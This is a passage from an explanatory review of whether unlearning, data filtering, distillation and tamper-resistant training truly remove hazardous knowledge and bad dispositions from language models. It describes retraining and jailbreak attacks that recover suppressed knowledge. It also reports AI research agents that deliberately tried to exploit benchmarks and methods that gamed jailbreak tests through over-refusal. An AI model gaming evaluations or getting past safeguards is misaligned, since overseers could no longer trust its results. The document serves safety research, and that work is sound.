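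O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences that developers apply after the original training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. These results are consistent with the filtered models lacking the knowledge.

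The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run more. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good data, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also small and had no chat training. A much more capable model might be better at inferring the missing facts from the biology it retains.

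Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about biology papers, and put them to the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract. They did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking could prevent this, because it disrupts how a model handles the topic even if the facts are in the prompt. The two defences therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text may gain little from having a model read it.

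Dispositions are harder to filter out than facts. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering didn't consistently improve resistance to retraining either when O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because those come from a few documents, whereas a model may have to know what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it.

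### Training a fresh copy of an unlearned model

Filtering doesn't help once a model has learned the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied an alternative based on distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Their first experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations that you can't distinguish removal from suppression by outputs alone.

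In one experiment, a small model learned English and Korean, and another learned only English. The bilingual model then trained to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When both were retrained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and trained to match the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Before this retraining, the third model and the formerly bilingual model had nearly identical outputs, but only the formerly bilingual model still had traces of Korean in its weights.

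In practice, a developer has no teacher that never saw the hazardous material, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. The students were much harder to retrain than the teachers. In some cases they resisted retraining almost as well as models trained on filtered data, in tests of up to 500 steps on the forgotten material. The students' resistance also depended on the quality of the teacher. In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The best teacher scored 1.3% on the unwanted skills and 80% on the wanted ones. A teacher made with RMU scored 6.8% and 62%, and its student was less resistant to retraining.

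Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (nothing left of the old weights). A higher α made the model more resistant to retraining, but also made the repair cost more. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering has to sort all of it.

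Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, the method again slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by about 4.9% and did not clearly beat other methods that lowered it by a similar amount. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, about 0.015% of its original training set. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step at little extra cost, but the small-model results may not hold at that scale.

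### Removable parts and tamper-resistant training

Developers could also decide in advance where a model will store hazardous knowledge. In gradient routing, proposed by Cloud and colleagues in 2024, training on selected examples changes only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete. The developer could also keep the full version for vetted users. Like filtering, the method needs labels during the original training, and some of the knowledge may leak into the rest of the network. Developers can check for leakage by retraining what remains after the deletion.

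Tamper-resistant training instead tries to make a finished model hard to retrain. TAR, the best-known method, simulates retraining attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. In Che and colleagues' tests, it resisted attacks fairly well but severely damaged the model's ability to converse. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and they cite earlier findings that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. Lee and colleagues tested two other defences. One looks for weights that can change slightly without affecting the outputs, and the other adds noise to the model's representation of the unwanted material. Both lost much of their effect as retraining continued.

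### Recent unlearning methods

Several unlearning methods from 2025 and 2026 claim to resist retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation of why older ones failed. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and retraining easily changes them back. According to the paper's approximate theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction *k* is

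1 − exp(−*c* σ*ₖ*² *T*),

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance of the activations along that direction, *T* is the amount of retraining and *c* is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it should reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The paper's method, MCU, therefore concentrates unlearning on the low-variance directions.

The table shows some of its results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The researchers retrained each model on 80% of the unlearned facts and tested it on the rest. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal outputs away from their original values, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes the shared directions from each training update.

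| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of the loss regained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% | 64.7% |

The last row is a large improvement on the 2024 methods, with almost no loss of general knowledge. MCU contributed little by itself, though, and most of the gain came from CIR. The theory also predicts that recovery will be slower, not impossible, so a longer attack might restore more.

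*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how unlearning updates alter each weight matrix. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material, models unlearned this way reproduced less of that material than models unlearned with ordinary updates. One version stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. The paper suggests this is because the new updates move the model's representations further, so undoing the change takes more retraining. If so, the method may mainly delay the material's recovery.

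Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, inserted matrices that erase chosen directions from a model's activations as it runs. After five rounds of retraining on related biology topics, their model answered 38.3% of the questions on the unlearned topic correctly, while models treated with rival methods all answered at least 50.6% correctly. Wu and colleagues describe the projection as irreversible, which is true for the activations that pass through it, but unlearning appears to train only the inserted matrices. Someone with a copy of the model could presumably take them out and recover the original. If so, the method suppresses the harmful information in a way that resists this kind of retraining, but doesn't remove it.

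Other recent results are less encouraging. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method and two older ones, and none withstood fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers work up to mid-2026, concludes that no family of methods it reviews makes a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data.

### Can automated researchers fix bad dispositions?

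A developer can't remove a disposition such as lying by filtering out a set of documents and retraining the model, so dispositions need a different approach. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for one. The agents invented training methods, tested them and built on the best ones. A retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably".

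The agents worked on ten failures separately: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. They trained open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about half an hour of training on one processor, and the agents could not use test questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

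For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks and calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the best methods achieved between 26% and 96%, depending on the failure.

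The study also used tests that the agents had not seen. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, one for each failure. Some of these benchmarks were fairly similar to the ones the agents had worked on. The power-seeking test, for example, used new games from the same collection. The audits with Petri were more independent, because an auditing model invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

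The improvement carried over much better for prompt injection than for deception. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. On prompt injection, the best method cut the score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1. On deception, it cut the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the agents had averaged 85% on the deception benchmarks. The Petri and benchmark scales differ, but a developer who saw only the benchmark results would probably have expected a more honest model.

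Training against several benchmarks was essential. When one group of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement there, but 2% on one unseen test and −12% on another. Methods could also score well on single jailbreak benchmarks by making models refuse harmless requests.

A merely suppressed behaviour could very probably have passed these tests, because all of them observed outputs. Nobody tried to bring the old behaviour back by retraining the models, and the researchers say they did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Many of the methods against jailbreaks edited the refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues had shown that anyone with the weights can erase it. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Such training changes how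 often a model gives answers it could already produce, and may leave the old tendency intact in situations the training did not cover.

The fixes also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They still passed the study's check for lost ability because, with 200 questions, it could only reliably detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

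In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours they closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the released model closed 72%. The researchers took the useful precaution of rejecting methods that made the model more aware of being tested. But the agents were trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

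*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more generally that when this work is automated, optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An agent that tries 150 methods and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour real improvements, but also any suppression that the test can't detect. Some agents tried to exploit the tests deliberately. The monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including ten in which the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of these became a reported method.

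### When is suppression enough?

Complete removal is rare, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that whether developers need it depends on the threat. Suppression is enough to stop ordinary users from extracting copyrighted text, since they can only send prompts. The survey's minimum for hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors is true removal, because some attackers may have the weights.

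There is a good case for accepting suppression in a closed model, even for hazardous knowledge. When Che and colleagues attacked one unlearned model, tampering with its weights recovered most of the lost knowledge. Someone who could only send prompts would have recovered almost none. The developer can also add other safeguards, such as a filter. If a model answers 1% of dangerous requests and the filter catches 95% of those answers, only 0.05% of the requests get an answer. If someone still gets through, the developer can see it in the logs, change the filter or close the account.

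The layers may fail together, which weakens this argument. A jailbreak that gets a disguised request past the model may also get it past the filter. If the filter catches only half of the answers that jailbreaks obtain, 0.5% get through, which is ten times as many. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to make attacks much less successful without stopping all of them. They also note the argument that resistance to tampering would be good evidence that even a closed model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppression in a closed model is probably adequate where a few successful jailbreaks would do limited harm and the developer can respond quickly. It is much less adequate where a single successful jailbreak could give someone knowledge that helps them carry out a mass-casualty attack.

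Fine-tuning services are an intermediate case. The provider keeps the weights, but customers supply the training data, and even harmless data can undo unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests a remedy that takes little compute: save the change in weights that unlearning produced and apply it again after each customer's training. This could make suppression workable for these services if the provider retests every customised model. It would not protect a model whose weights the customer can download.

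Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't filter or log the outputs of downloaded copies, or recall them. The same is true of stolen copies of a closed model. Suppression gives little protection in either case, because a few hundred steps of retraining have typically been enough to reverse it. Filtering hazardous data out of training isn't perfect either, since an attacker with enough of that data could presumably still retrain the model. But the attacker would have to find the data first, which isn't necessary when the model's knowledge is only suppressed.

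Removal also hurts legitimate users, since the same biology is useful for developing vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the provider of a closed model could filter the training data and then let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. Because the filtered model can still use dangerous information when it appears in the prompt, the provider could control who has the capability by controlling access to the database. For the most dangerous knowledge, this seems better than leaving it in the weights and relying on refusals.

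Restricting who can use a model isn't enough when the problem is a disposition, such as deceiving users or cheating on tasks, because the behaviour occurs during authorised use, quite possibly in the developer's own systems. Monitoring can catch some of it, and a low rate across many kinds of situation may be an acceptable standard when no one can demonstrate removal. But developers keep training their models after a safety intervention, and each round could bring the tendency back, so they would have to repeat the tests every time, including those in unfamiliar contexts.
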